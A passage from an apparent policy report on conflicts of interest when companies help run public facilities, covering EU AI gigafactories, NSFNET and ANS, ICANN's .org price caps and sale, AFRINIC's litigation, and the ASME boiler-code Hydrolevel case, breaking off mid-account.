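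Suppliers have a still closer interest. A consortium without a technology supplier must choose one by a fair, open and transparent tender. The regulation has no matching tender rule for a consortium that already includes a supplier, such as a chip maker. Instead, the agreement between the consortium and EuroHPC must provide for "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards", which the regulation does not define. The chip maker would be on both sides of the sale and could earn more by overcharging the gigafactory than it lost as a part-owner. At a minimum, the safeguards would need to include an independent check on its prices.

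EuroHPC opened its competition for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes up to seven facilities, "led by industry", with more than €20 billion of private investment. One part of the competition closed on 3 December 2026. The deadline for the other is now 4 February 2027 because some countries needed more time to commit their money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

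Large cloud companies may gain influence over gigafactories without joining a consortium. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, examines the tender documents. The EU chose to buy computing time in advance instead of paying for construction, and has committed €1 billion for the first phase, which countries must at least match. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. If seven gigafactories shared €2 billion equally, each would have about €290 million in guaranteed public purchases, so most of its income would have to come from elsewhere.

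The tender allows global cloud companies to fill that gap as *anchor customers*, large buyers whose early contracts make a project financially viable. They may run their own services on the machines, and some of the EU's conditions on technological independence may not apply to those services. Open Future objects that the most likely buyers are the companies whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. That is a prediction, since EuroHPC has not yet chosen a consortium. The tender requires bidders that depend on a few large customers to present a plan, with deadlines, for finding others. But a customer that pays for a third of a facility can ask for particular hardware or priority in the queue, and a limit on board seats would not prevent that.

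Denmark's Gefion supercomputer belongs largely to a donor, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Unlike an investor, a foundation has no shareholders to enrich, and it may care a good deal about public science. Even so, if Novo Nordisk or a laboratory that the foundation funds applied for time on Gefion, the foundation would have a stake in the application. Recusal works poorly here because the foundation would still appoint, directly or indirectly, the people who decide.

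### Officials who came from industry

Governments also bring company experience into public computing by hiring people from industry. An investor chairs the UK's Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that backs British AI firms, and South Korea's government has put former company AI researchers in senior posts. These people have authority that EuroHPC's observers lack, but because they are officials, a limit on industry seats would not apply to them.

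Investors and former company researchers can have different conflicts of interest. An investor may still hold stakes in firms that want public support, or in those firms' rivals. A former company researcher may have sold every share but still be friends with applicants from an old employer, or hope to return there. Officials can deal with financial conflicts by selling shares or staying out of particular cases, provided they declare their holdings in enough detail for someone else to spot the overlap. Loyalty and career hopes are harder to declare. An official with a wide brief can also help a former employer without ever seeing its application, for instance by deciding that the country needs a few large models built by big companies instead of many small projects.

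## What happened when companies helped run research networks and supercomputers?

NSF has let companies help run its shared facilities since the 1980s, when IBM and the telephone company MCI helped run the NSFNET backbone, a long-distance network that connected universities' regional networks to one another and to NSF's supercomputer centres. In 1990, IBM and MCI set up a nonprofit that took over running the backbone. NSF let the nonprofit sell businesses access over the same lines and did not tell the nonprofit's competitors. Congress and NSF's inspector general looked into the arrangement, so it is unusually well documented.

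### How a public network acquired a private sales force

NSF linked its supercomputer centres in 1986, but the lines soon became congested, and in 1987 it held a competition for a faster replacement. Merit, a nonprofit organisation of nine Michigan universities, won it with IBM, which supplied hardware and software, and MCI, which supplied the lines. NSF agreed to pay $14 million over five years and later doubled the sum to pay for upgrades, as traffic grew more than fifty-fold. Kahin and McConnell (1992), in *Toward a Public Metanetwork*, attribute such arrangements to a dislike of government ownership and a wish to attract private investment. Regional networks used the backbone for free, but only for traffic that supported research and education.

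In June 1990, Merit, IBM and MCI told Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, that they were creating a nonprofit company, which became Advanced Network and Services (ANS). A 1991 press article, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Who Paid for the Internet?*, put IBM and MCI's contribution at $10 million. Merit kept its agreement with NSF and subcontracted the network to ANS. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah, 2001) reconstructs what happened next from letters and press reports. On 10 September, Wolff approved the subcontract in writing and agreed that ANS could attach new users to the backbone, "including commercial users". The partners announced the new company within days, but neither they nor NSF mentioned that ANS could sell access to commercial users.

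ANS then ran two networks on the same lines and switches. University traffic travelled on NSFNET under NSF's rules, and paying customers used ANSnet, which had looser rules. The networks were separated only in software, so congestion on one slowed the other. As with processor time, backbone capacity used by one group was unavailable to the other.

As a nonprofit, ANS could not sell commercial access, so in May 1991 it formed a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE. Other firms, such as PSI and UUNET, already ran commercial networks, and NSF let them exchange research traffic with universities over the backbone. But only ANS CO+RE could send commercial traffic across the backbone to the regional networks.

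Wolff's letter required commercial users to pay at least the full average cost of their connections and added traffic, and ANS CO+RE to pay into an "infrastructure pool" for the benefit of the regional networks. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter and persistent critic of ANS, repeated hearsay in *A Report of the Resource Allocation Committee* (1993) that the pool probably held less than $200,000 after three years in which NSF had paid about $30 million for the backbone.

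### The 1992 hearing

NSF released copies of the agreements after a competitor asked for them. William Schrader, the head of PSI, dated the release to December 1991, 15 months after Wolff's letter, while Kesan and Shah wrote that the agreements went undisclosed for almost a year. Either way, ANS CO+RE had signed its first commercial customer before its rivals could read the terms.

The House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network* (1992) collects the statements from a hearing on 12 March 1992. Schrader of PSI gave the most critical testimony, and he had a reason to be critical because PSI competed with ANS for customers. PSI had itself grown out of a regional network that NSF funded.

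Schrader's most useful evidence was about overlapping posts. Douglas Van Houweling had chaired Merit when it subcontracted the backbone to ANS. He also chaired ANS and its for-profit subsidiary, so he led both sides of the deal. He was still on Merit's board, and as a vice provost of the University of Michigan he oversaw Merit's president. Schrader added that ANS hired Merit back to do some of the technical work. He argued that nobody in that chain was independent enough to withhold payment for poor work.

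Three ANS directors, two of them from IBM and MCI, also sat on the council that advised federal agencies on spending for the national research network. According to Schrader, no rival network company had a seat. An ANS vice president headed the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and Schrader thought this gave ANS early knowledge of new ones.

These were conflicts of interest, though none of them proves that anyone made a biased decision. Van Houweling, who testified for Merit, acknowledged that he chaired ANS and described its board as broadly representative, but his written statement did not discuss the overlap. He answered the charge that ANS had taken over a public asset by saying that the government had transferred no property to ANS, which owned its equipment and leased its lines, and that the subsidiary's surplus went back into the network.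 He could also point to satisfied users in the association of regional networks, whose members included both ANS and PSI. The association praised NSF's management and wanted the restrictions on commercial traffic lifted for everybody.

Wolff told the subcommittee that NSF had made special arrangements to stop ANS's private customers from slowing university traffic. He said NSF exercised control mainly through regular meetings with Merit, IBM, MCI, the State of Michigan and ANS. The people at those meetings knew the network best, but NSF was supposed to be checking them, and their competitors were absent. An outside panel had rated Merit's work "excellent" after eighteen months, but that was before ANS existed.

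### What were the companies' contributions worth?

NSF accepted the partnership partly because the companies were paying much of the bill. Van Houweling said that Merit and its partners had put in more than four dollars for every dollar from NSF. Schrader disputed the prices behind that claim. He said IBM's equipment was counted as a contribution of about $100,000 per site, when commercial equipment would have done the job for $25,000. Kesan and Shah report that Cook went through ANS's tax filings and found that, on the most generous reading, ANS had contributed 4 percent more than the government, and on a stricter one it had made a profit.

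Van Houweling counted all the partners and Cook looked only at ANS, so their figures aren't quite comparable, but the gap is wide enough to matter. If Cook's stricter reading was right, NSF gave up control of who could sell access in return for very little. An independent valuation at the start, like those EuroHPC now requires for some in-kind contributions, would have settled most of the argument.

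The two sides also disagreed about quality. In March 1992, Schrader complained that less than half of the upgraded network was working after 15 months of full payments. Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) reports that the upgraded network ended up ten times as stable as the old one. Both accounts could be true, since the upgrade could have been late but stable once finished.

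### Did ANS hold back its rivals?

In 1991, several commercial networks set up the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX) to exchange traffic on equal terms. Late that year, CIX asked ANS to join, but ANS refused the standard terms. Joining would have ended its position as the only seller of commercial access to the universities' networks, because rivals' customers could have reached them too. Kesan and Shah call the refusal "completely rational" and blame NSF for putting ANS in a position where refusing made sense.

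They also say that ANS greatly impeded competition for almost four years, which seems like an overestimate. ANS connected to CIX provisionally in June 1992, three months after the hearing, and became a full member in February 1994. The outright refusal lasted well under a year. Even so, a new firm can lose many customers in that time, and Schrader alleged that ANS's salespeople warned prospective customers that ANS could disconnect PSI and other networks at any time.

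### What the inspector general found

Congress asked NSF's inspector general to review the affair. According to Kesan and Shah's summary, the 1993 report did not find that NSF had been wrong to open the network to business, since wider connections also helped researchers and the decision fitted NSF's mission. But NSF had kept so few records of its reasons that the investigators had to reconstruct them from interviews two years later. They found no sign that a supervisor, outside experts or the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, had reviewed the decision, and concluded that NSF should have announced it. NSF accepted the findings.

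This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The policy favoured one company, but the investigators could defend its general direction. Nobody showed that IBM or MCI had got NSF to act against its own judgement, though the missing records make it just as hard to prove that they hadn't.

Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have invited bids for the right to sell commercial access, and the evidence supports them. NSF received three technically capable proposals in 1987, and more than 30 firms sent comments when it planned the next network in 1992. Kesan and Shah trace much of the trouble to the original agreement, which did not mention commercial use, so Wolff had no rule to apply when ANS asked for permission.

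ANS's rivals proposed more company involvement as a remedy. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, asked NSF to add more commercial providers to its advisory boards. This would have weakened ANS's advantage but also given more of NSF's future suppliers a say in what the agency bought.

NSF changed its methods by publishing a draft plan for comment and replacing the single backbone with several competing commercial ones, which connected at exchange points run by four different companies. The National Science Board had extended Merit's agreement by up to 18 months, which Schrader estimated was worth up to $15 million to ANS. NSF retired the backbone in April 1995.

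When NSF chose MCI to run a new high-speed research network, Sprint protested to the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. Sprint alleged, among other things, a conflict of interest between an MCI subcontractor and a member of the National Science Board. An indignant opinion column in Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine (1994) reported that the office dismissed the protest without judging its merits. The office said it had no jurisdiction because NSF had made the award as a *cooperative agreement*, a form of funding in which the agency works alongside the recipient.

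### National LambdaRail

Universities owned the next network themselves. National LambdaRail was a nonprofit with 12,000 miles of optical fibre, which researchers used to move data too large for the ordinary internet. Its members struggled to pay for it, and by 2011 it had run at a loss for years.

That year, the Chan Soon-Shiong Institute for Advanced Health took over the network's management and finances, and its founder, the billionaire doctor Patrick Soon-Shiong, became the network's chief executive. He saw the fibre as the backbone of a national system for health information, and he owned health-technology businesses that might have used such a system. His plan would have considerably changed the purpose of a network that served physicists and astronomers as well as doctors.

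It is unclear how much money Soon-Shiong actually put in. The headline of Chan Soon-Shiong Institute for Advanced Health's *Institute for Advanced Health Announces High Performance Secure "National Health Intranet"* (2011) says the institute "provides" $100 million in funding. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Soon-Shiong to Invest $100 Million in 'Alternative Internet'* (2011) reported more cautiously that the institute "intends to invest" more than that amount. It also reported that some of the money was for old debts. The network shut down in 2014.

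It is also unclear whether the universities could still overrule their new chief executive, and whether the shutdown was connected to his plans. Without him, the network might have closed sooner because of its unpaid bills. The announcements do show that one donor gained day-to-day control of a university-owned network by taking responsibility for its debts. Rules on board seats would not have prevented this, because the universities already held the seats but didn't have the money to pay the debts.

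### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020, the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM assembled the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week. It gave researchers free time on government supercomputers, university machines and commercial clouds. By that November, the consortium had 43 members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and about 600 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). It had received more than 175 proposals by then and eventually supported over 100 projects.

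Researchers applied through a single website, and a panel of experts reviewed their proposals, often within days. A second committee then assigned each approved project to a machine. The organisations that supplied the machines had representatives on that committee, so donors helped decide which projects ran on their own equipment. The NAIRR pilot's matching committee works the same way.

This arrangement makes sense because a cloud company's engineer knows whether a drug-screening program will run well on the company's machines, and a reviewer with a background in virology probably doesn't. The donors could not admit a project that the reviewers had rejected, but they could steer the most newsworthy projects to themselves and leave the awkward ones to the public centres. The arrangement probably did researchers little harm in 2020, when fewer than 200 teams were asking for a share of some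 of the largest machines in the world. The same committee would have more power over a pool with a long queue, where a project that no provider wants may be left waiting.

Most published accounts of the consortium come from the people who ran it. They list the numbers of members, machines and projects, and by those measures it was very successful. In 2021 a White House group proposed a permanent computing reserve on the same model. But these numbers can't show whether donors treated projects evenly. That would require a record of the projects each provider passed over.

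### Supercomputers that scientists share out

XSEDE, the NSF programme that preceded ACCESS, allocated time on national supercomputers from 2011 to 2022. Companies had no role in deciding who got time. A committee of researchers who used such machines in their own work met four times a year to review large requests. If a funding agency had already approved the science, the committee did not judge it again. It assessed whether the method suited the problem, the estimate of computing time was sound, and the team would use the machine efficiently.

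Reviewers stayed out of decisions on proposals from their own institutions and close collaborators. Recusal works fairly well on a committee like this, because it has dozens of members and each has a conflict on only a few proposals.

ACCESS now sorts requests by size. Teams apply for credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. Requests for up to 400,000 credits need little more than a short project description, while those for more than three million go to a full review panel that considers them twice a year. A few very large projects, such as climate or protein simulations, take a large share of the time, while the many small requests use little of it.

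Established users have an advantage in winning those large allocations, even though no company is involved. Applicants must show how fast their programs run and how well they use many processors at once, which is easiest if they have already run them on a similar machine. The strong NAIRR request in Michael and Middelkoop's comparison, for example, relied on a measured training run. Many reviewers also belong to established groups, so they are more likely to know the programs those groups use. Recusal doesn't address this, because a reviewer can favour familiar work without having any tie to the applicant.

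Some of this advantage is fair, because a team that has tuned its program wastes less of a scarce machine's time, which benefits the public. Newcomers can also use the small, nearly automatic allocations to collect the measurements they need. The unfair part is hard to isolate because a newcomer's weaker proposal may reflect either a weaker project or less practice at writing for this committee.

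This makes it harder to blame companies for bias in an AI computing pool. If a pool with a chip maker on its board gives most of its computing time to well-known laboratories, a committee of professors might have done the same.

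## How have internet naming and address bodies handled directors who gain from their decisions?

Internet naming and address bodies have mostly tightened their conflict-of-interest rules after scandals. The new rules have worked fairly well at keeping sitting directors away from decisions that affect their employers. They have done much less about former officials, or about members who pursue their interests through votes and lawsuits. Names and addresses are like processor time in that one party's use leaves less for others, but they also have an open market price, which most research computing lacks.

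The best-documented body is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998. It decides which top-level domains exist, such as .com or .org, and signs a contract with the *registry* that runs each one. Registries sell names wholesale to *registrars*, which sell them to the public. Both pay ICANN, mainly through a small fee on each registration, renewal and transfer. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reported that ICANN expected about 230 million of these transactions in the year to June 2026. ICANN's income therefore comes from the companies it oversees and grows when they sell more.

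ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, and the bodies for internet addresses, country domains and generic domains pick two each. Registries and registrars choose one of the two generic-domain directors on their own. A body for ordinary users picks one more, and the chief executive has the last seat. People from the domain industry have often reached the board by the other routes too.

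### The chair who joined an applicant

In June 2011, ICANN's board voted to let organisations apply for new top-level domains. Peter Dengate Thrush, its chair since 2007, had helped to draw up the plans, according to The Independent's *Domain name 'superstar' to take the helm at Top Level*. He left the board that month, and within a month of the vote he became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a small company listed in London. Murphy (2011) reported in *Former ICANN chair joins M+M* that the company planned to apply for potentially dozens of the new domains. It gave him options to buy 15 million shares at 8p each, so every penny the share price rose above 8p would be worth £150,000 to him.

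Dengate Thrush stood to gain from a policy decision, since the vote created the market that his new employer wanted to enter. ICANN had no cooling-off period at the time, so nothing stopped him from taking the job. Nobody showed that the job influenced his vote, and the programme had been in preparation for years. But an outsider could not rule out that influence, and this kind of uncertainty is why the National Academies committee judges conflicts by the circumstances rather than the motive.

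That October, ICANN (2011) ordered a review of its conflict rules and promised to avoid even the appearance of a conflict in the meantime. In December, the board resolved that a director who approves an application for a new domain must wait 12 months after the decision before working for any company involved in that domain. Read literally, this rule would not have applied to Dengate Thrush, because he voted for the programme as a whole and left before ICANN had any applications to approve.

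A subcommittee on ethics then checked every director's statement of interests for links to the new domains. Its members were themselves directors, including some who had declared a conflict and then, ICANN said, "mitigated that conflict". ICANNWiki's *ICANN Board* lists seven people who stood aside from a February 2012 decision on a further round of domains, along with their employers. They included Steve Crocker, who ran a consulting firm and had succeeded Dengate Thrush as chair, Bruce Tonkin of the registrar Melbourne IT, and a non-voting board member who was an executive of the registry operator Afilias.

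Recusal on this scale made the board hard to run. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2012), directors with conflicts did not know which meetings and workshops they could attend. The board also could not act in writing between meetings, because written decisions needed unanimous consent, which a single conflicted member made impossible.

On 10 April 2012, ICANN's board delegated its authority over the new domains to a committee "without conflicted members", as far as the law and ICANN's bylaws allowed. Eleven of the 16 voting directors sat on it. Directors with conflicts no longer had to leave the room for each item about the new domains, because the committee now handled that business. This arrangement suits a conflict that would otherwise recur at every meeting.

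The committee depended on the other directors' judgement of who had a conflict. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2012) records that in March the board asked the ethics subcommittee to look again at one unnamed director after new information came up at a meeting. In June, the board added Judith Vazquez, a Philippine businesswoman, to the committee after the subcommittee accepted her word that her conflict had ended. Murphy's *ICANN director withdrew gTLD application* (2012) reports, based on the minutes, that she had applied for a domain herself and withdrawn the bid at the last minute. Murphy also found that the committee now had four members whose conflicts had been "mitigated".

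Withdrawing an application ends the direct financial stake, but a would-be applicant still has her knowledge of the business, which a board might reasonably want, and her views on how ICANN should treat applicants. A firmer rule would have required someone outside the board to decide on mitigation.

### Price caps and the sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit, has run .org since 2003. Its parent is the Internet Society, a charity that depends heavily on PIR's income. PIR's 2013 contract with ICANN capped the wholesale price of a .org name at $8.25 that year and allowed increases of up to 10 percent in each later year.

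ICANN's staff negotiated the next contract with PIR from May 2018, mostly by telephone. They briefed the board at a workshop in January 2019, and nobody took minutes. More than 3,000 public comments opposed ICANN's proposal to drop the price cap and six supported it, according to *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, a letter from California's attorney general (Becerra, 2020). The cap still ended on 30 June 2019. ICANN argued that more than 1,200 newer domains had contracts without caps and that competition from them would hold prices down. This argument is weaker for existing customers, since a charity that has printed its .org address on leaflets for twenty years cannot cheaply switch to another domain.

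On 13 November 2019, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. There were about 10.5 million .org names, so each extra dollar on the yearly fee would bring in about $10.5 million a year.

Ethos had close links to former ICANN staff. Fadi Chehadé was ICANN's chief executive from 2012 to 2016, according to Project Syndicate's *Fadi Chehadé*. The Internet Governance Project, a university research group that comments on ICANN, reported that he had registered Ethos's web address on 7 May 2019, after ICANN had closed public comments on the caps and less than eight weeks before the caps ended. Ethos's "chief purpose officer" had worked for him at ICANN. Ethos at first listed only her and its founder as staff, and later said that Chehadé was an adviser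 on the deal. In 2020, Domain Name Wire found him listed on Ethos's website as co-chief executive.

These facts look bad, but they prove less than critics claimed. Chehadé had left ICANN more than three years earlier and had no vote on the caps. The proposal to drop them was public, so any investor could have acted on it. No document shows that he knew anything beyond the public proposal or influenced the staff who negotiated. A 12-month cooling-off period would have expired long before.

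PIR's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to the sale, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised the state's charities, and ICANN (2020) acknowledged that it was one of them. His office demanded documents in January 2020, and on 15 April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He objected that Ethos had no record of running a registry, that its investors and plans were largely unknown, and that the debt could force cuts. He also objected to the clause that made renewal of the .org contract nearly automatic, which he thought made sense for a proven non-profit but not for a newcomer.

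A letter from California's attorney general opposing the sale of the .org registry arrived a day before ICANN's board was due to meet. Murphy (2020) thought it plausible that the directors had been ready to approve the sale until then, though the board has never said so. The board refused consent on 30 April 2020, with one director recused out of caution.

ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explains why the board refused to approve the Internet Society's sale of PIR, the registry that runs .org, to Ethos Capital. The directors noted that the loan financing the sale would serve the buyers and the Internet Society, not .org's users, and that PIR would not disclose the exact stakes of Ethos's investors. PIR had offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to set up a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to its policies on censorship and users' data. This did not persuade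 the board, because PIR's directors would have approved the council's members and the owners could have captured it.

The directors wrote that Becerra's letter did not by itself determine the outcome, but they listed his promise to take "whatever action necessary" among the factors that made refusal reasonable. The board had held about 30 briefings on the sale and may well have reached the same decision on its own. Nobody can know, because the one outsider with legal power over ICANN had already told it what to do.

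Ethos replied that the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The Internet Governance Project also objected, arguing that strong promises in the contract mattered more than who owned the registry. It pointed out that a rival non-profit bidding for .org was also full of ICANN insiders, including ICANN's first chair, Esther Dyson. In a small industry, opponents of a deal may have held the same posts as its backers.

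### What the Namecheap ruling changed

In February 2020, Namecheap, a registrar that manages more than 10 million names, challenged the removal of the price caps. Namecheap also had a financial stake, because registrars pay the wholesale price. It brought the challenge under ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which three outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own articles of incorporation or bylaws.

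Namecheap won part of its case against ICANN in December 2022. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) found that ICANN had not acted openly when it dropped the price caps on .org and .info, and had not followed its procedures for judging the public interest. It also found that staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board. The panel rejected the claim that ICANN had discriminated between registries and dismissed the claims about .biz because they were filed too late.

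The arbitrators had trouble finding out why ICANN had acted as it did, because ICANN claimed lawyer-client privilege for almost all its internal documents. That left them with virtually no written record of its reasoning. NSF's inspector general had faced a similar lack of records on the NSFNET backbone.

The panel could declare a violation but only recommend a remedy. Under ICANN's bylaws, the panel's rulings are binding, but the same section lets the board decline to comply if it gives reasons. The panel admitted that the two provisions were hard to reconcile and followed the more specific one. It recommended that the board hire an economist, consider whether caps served the public, and try to amend the contracts if they did. ICANN had to pay the arbitration fees of about $856,000.

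On 10 November 2024, nearly two years later, the board decided to leave the caps off. ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) show that four people recused themselves. Edmon Chung and Harald Alvestrand worked for registry operators, and James Galvin stepped aside out of caution. Sarah Deutsch sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that had challenged ICANN on a similar issue. By 2024 disclosure had become routine and covered loyalties as well as financial interests.

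The board relied on Gregory Leonard, an economist ICANN had hired. He found that PIR had not raised its price in the four years since the caps ended, and that .info's price had risen no faster than the old cap allowed. He concluded that neither registry had lasting market power. Namecheap replied that the registries were probably waiting for the case to finish before raising prices. Leonard also based his conclusion partly on PIR's aims as a non-profit, which overcharging would go against. That reasoning is awkward for ICANN because the protection would have ended if the sale had gone through.

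Namecheap got little more from the courts. A California judge confirmed the ruling in February 2025, but in July the court said it could not force ICANN to negotiate prices with the registries, Domain Incite reported. Namecheap dropped a second review in November 2025 but kept the right to start another.

By mid-2025, the price of .org had still not risen. The wholesale price of .info had gone from $10.84 to $19, according to Domain Incite, close to the $19.20 it would have reached with six yearly increases of 10 percent under the old cap. Removing the cap had therefore cost .info's customers very little up to then. The registry behind .info now belongs to Identity Digital, which is owned by Ethos Capital, where Chehadé is one of two managers. Ethos failed to acquire .org but did acquire one of the two registries whose price caps the arbitrators had examined.

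### Nominet and auDA: members who vote

ICANN has no shareholders or members who can vote out its directors at a meeting. Two national registries have voting members, and most of the active members earn their living from domain names.

Nominet, the non-profit that runs .uk, gives members more votes the more .uk names they manage, up to a cap, so registrars hold most of the power. For years, critics worried that large registrars or traders in names would use that power to get cheap names and favourable rules. In 2010, Parliament passed reserve powers for ministers to step in if a registry failed badly.

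In the 2021 revolt, by contrast, members accused the managers of serving themselves. Simon Blackler, who ran a web-hosting company, led a campaign that complained of higher prices, rising executive pay, less money for charity and costly ventures unrelated to .uk. On 22 March, members voted by about 53 percent to 47 to remove five directors, including the chair and the chief executive, who had resigned the day before.

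In this case the voters' interests largely matched the public's, since registrars profit from a lower wholesale price and some of the saving reaches customers. That was partly luck, because the same voters could also remove a board that refused to relax a rule against abusive registrations, and the owner of a single .uk name who isn't a member would have no say.

The Australian government intervened in auDA, the non-profit that runs .au with the government's endorsement. auDA had only a few hundred members representing the holders of about three million names. Two classes of members, suppliers and customers, elected most of its board. Traders in names could join and vote on rules that affected the value of the names they owned. In 2017, the chair resigned shortly before a members' vote on whether to remove him.

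The federal communications department reviewed auDA and concluded in April 2018 that its management framework was no longer fit for purpose. It set new terms for endorsing auDA, which had to broaden its membership and have a nomination committee vet board candidates. The department criticised how auDA was run but did not show that any particular policy had enriched a director. It could require these changes because the government could give auDA's job to somebody else. That threat works without proof of wrongdoing, but a minister can also use it to pressure a board for bad reasons.

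### AFRINIC: a registry and its largest litigant

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a non-profit in Mauritius, hands out the numerical addresses that networks in Africa need. Older addresses, known as IPv4, are nearly all in use worldwide, so companies buy and lease them. AFRINIC charges modest fees for addresses that have a high resale price, which has contributed to two kinds of problems.

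In the first case, an independent researcher and South African journalists used public records in 2019 to trace large blocks of addresses to businesses they linked to a long-serving AFRINIC employee. The employee left. AFRINIC's own audit later found that about four million addresses had been misappropriated, some from its unused stock and others from old holders who had stopped keeping track of them. The gain came directly from the addresses and required no vote.

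The second dispute is with Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng. AFRINIC gave it 6,291,456 addresses in four blocks, starting in July 2013. At an assumed $20 each, they would be worth about $126 million. In 2021, AFRINIC tried to take them back, arguing that the company had broken the terms of the allocation. Cloud Innovation denied this and won a court order that stopped the recovery. Its lawsuits also froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for a time.

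Emmanuel Vitus, a consultant and persistent critic of Cloud Innovation, has followed the case for the industry site CircleID. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links the company to 81 percent of the AFRINIC addresses that measurements placed on other continents. Vitus accepts that using addresses abroad is not automatically a breach, and the courts have not settled the point.

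The litigation helped leave AFRINIC without a functioning board. Directors' terms ran out and AFRINIC could not hold valid elections, so in 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius put it under a receiver, an official who runs a company on the court's behalf. The receiver organised an election in June 2025 but annulled it after a dispute over powers of attorney, the documents that let one person cast other members' votes. A second election in September produced a new board.

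Between the two elections, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC under a liquidator of the company's choosing. It argued that only a supervised handover would protect the networks that rely on the registry. The court is likely to hear the petition in February 2027, according to Vitus in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. He got the date from a judge and other unnamed sources, and found no published order setting it.

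Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC also disagree over who counts as a member. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* that an order of June 2025 directed officials to enter Cloud Innovation as a member under company law, which brings rights to vote and to help appoint directors. Eight days later, a judge orally described the company as simply a "resource member", one that holds addresses. The company's name appeared on the official register on 9 October 2026, and the receiver demanded its removal on 29 October.

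If Cloud Innovation keeps the entry, the largest litigant against AFRINIC will have a formal say in how it is run. If it loses the entry, the registry will have stripped a customer of rights that a court seemed to grant. Meanwhile, the registry has continued its ordinary work, and AFRINIC (2026) announced that its chair, Adewale Adedokun, would bring members together in Cape Town on 18 November to discuss six draft policies. CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* argues that the registry's proposed new constitution will help only if it restrains insiders and administrators as well as outside companies. That seems right, since AFRINIC has suffered from both.

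### Undisclosed clients and the 2026 round

ICANN opened a new round of applications for generic top-level domains (gTLDs) in 2026, its first since 2012. The committee of unconflicted directors did not carry over automatically, because the 2012 resolution gave it power over that year's round only, though the resolution also told the chief executive to write a procedure for creating such committees in future. The 12-month employment bar refers to "any new gTLD application", so it would apply again unless the board replaced it. It would still not cover a director who votes on the rules and leaves before the applications come up for decision.

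Conflict rules for directors also don't cover the people who write the first drafts of policy. Volunteers in ICANN's working groups draft most of its domain policy, and they must file statements of interest. Lawyers and consultants could leave clients' names out of these statements where professional secrecy required it. Registries and registrars, whose own interests are obvious, objected to this exemption, while trademark lawyers defended it.

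In 2024, ICANN published a draft code of conduct that would bar people from work in which they could not say whom they represented. Other members of a working group cannot allow for a participant's bias if they don't know whose interests that person represents. Lawyers had a reasonable objection, since a company planning to bid for a domain may not want rivals to know, but a client that wants secrecy can still submit a public comment through its trade association.

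A company that Lu Heng controls submitted ten of the 16 applications from Africa in the new round, according to CircleID's *ICANN’s New gTLD Round Draws 16 African Applications*. ICANN must now judge these applications after opposing the revival of a petition against AFRINIC by Cloud Innovation, which has the same owner. Anyone may apply, and the number of applications is not evidence of a breach.

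## How do companies steer technical standards bodies?

Companies steer standards bodies mostly by having their employees write the drafts, chair the committees and turn up to vote. They usually do this within the rules.

A standards body publishes documents that specify how a product must perform or fit with other products. A standard might specify the dimensions of a plug or the radio signals between a phone and a mast. Most of these bodies are private non-profits whose committees consist largely of volunteers on company salaries. Standards are usually officially optional, but governments copy them into law, and insurers and large buyers require them.

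A few words in a standard can be worth a great deal to one firm. Suppose a draft standard for car chargers says that a mechanical latch must hold the cable in place. A firm that uses a magnet has to redesign its product or lose customers, and a firm with a patent on the best latch can charge other firms for a licence. Requiring the cable to stay in place under a specified force would be just as safe and would favour no firm.

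### A letter about boilers

Heating boilers can explode if they run dry, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. By the early 1980s, 46 states had adopted the code. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small rival, Hydrolevel, brought out one with a time delay. Bubbling water could briefly uncover Hydrolevel's probe, which sat at a fixed height, and the delay kept the boiler from shutting down needlessly when this happened. In early 1971, a large gas company in Brooklyn switched to Hydrolevel.

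According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues then met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at an insurer controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

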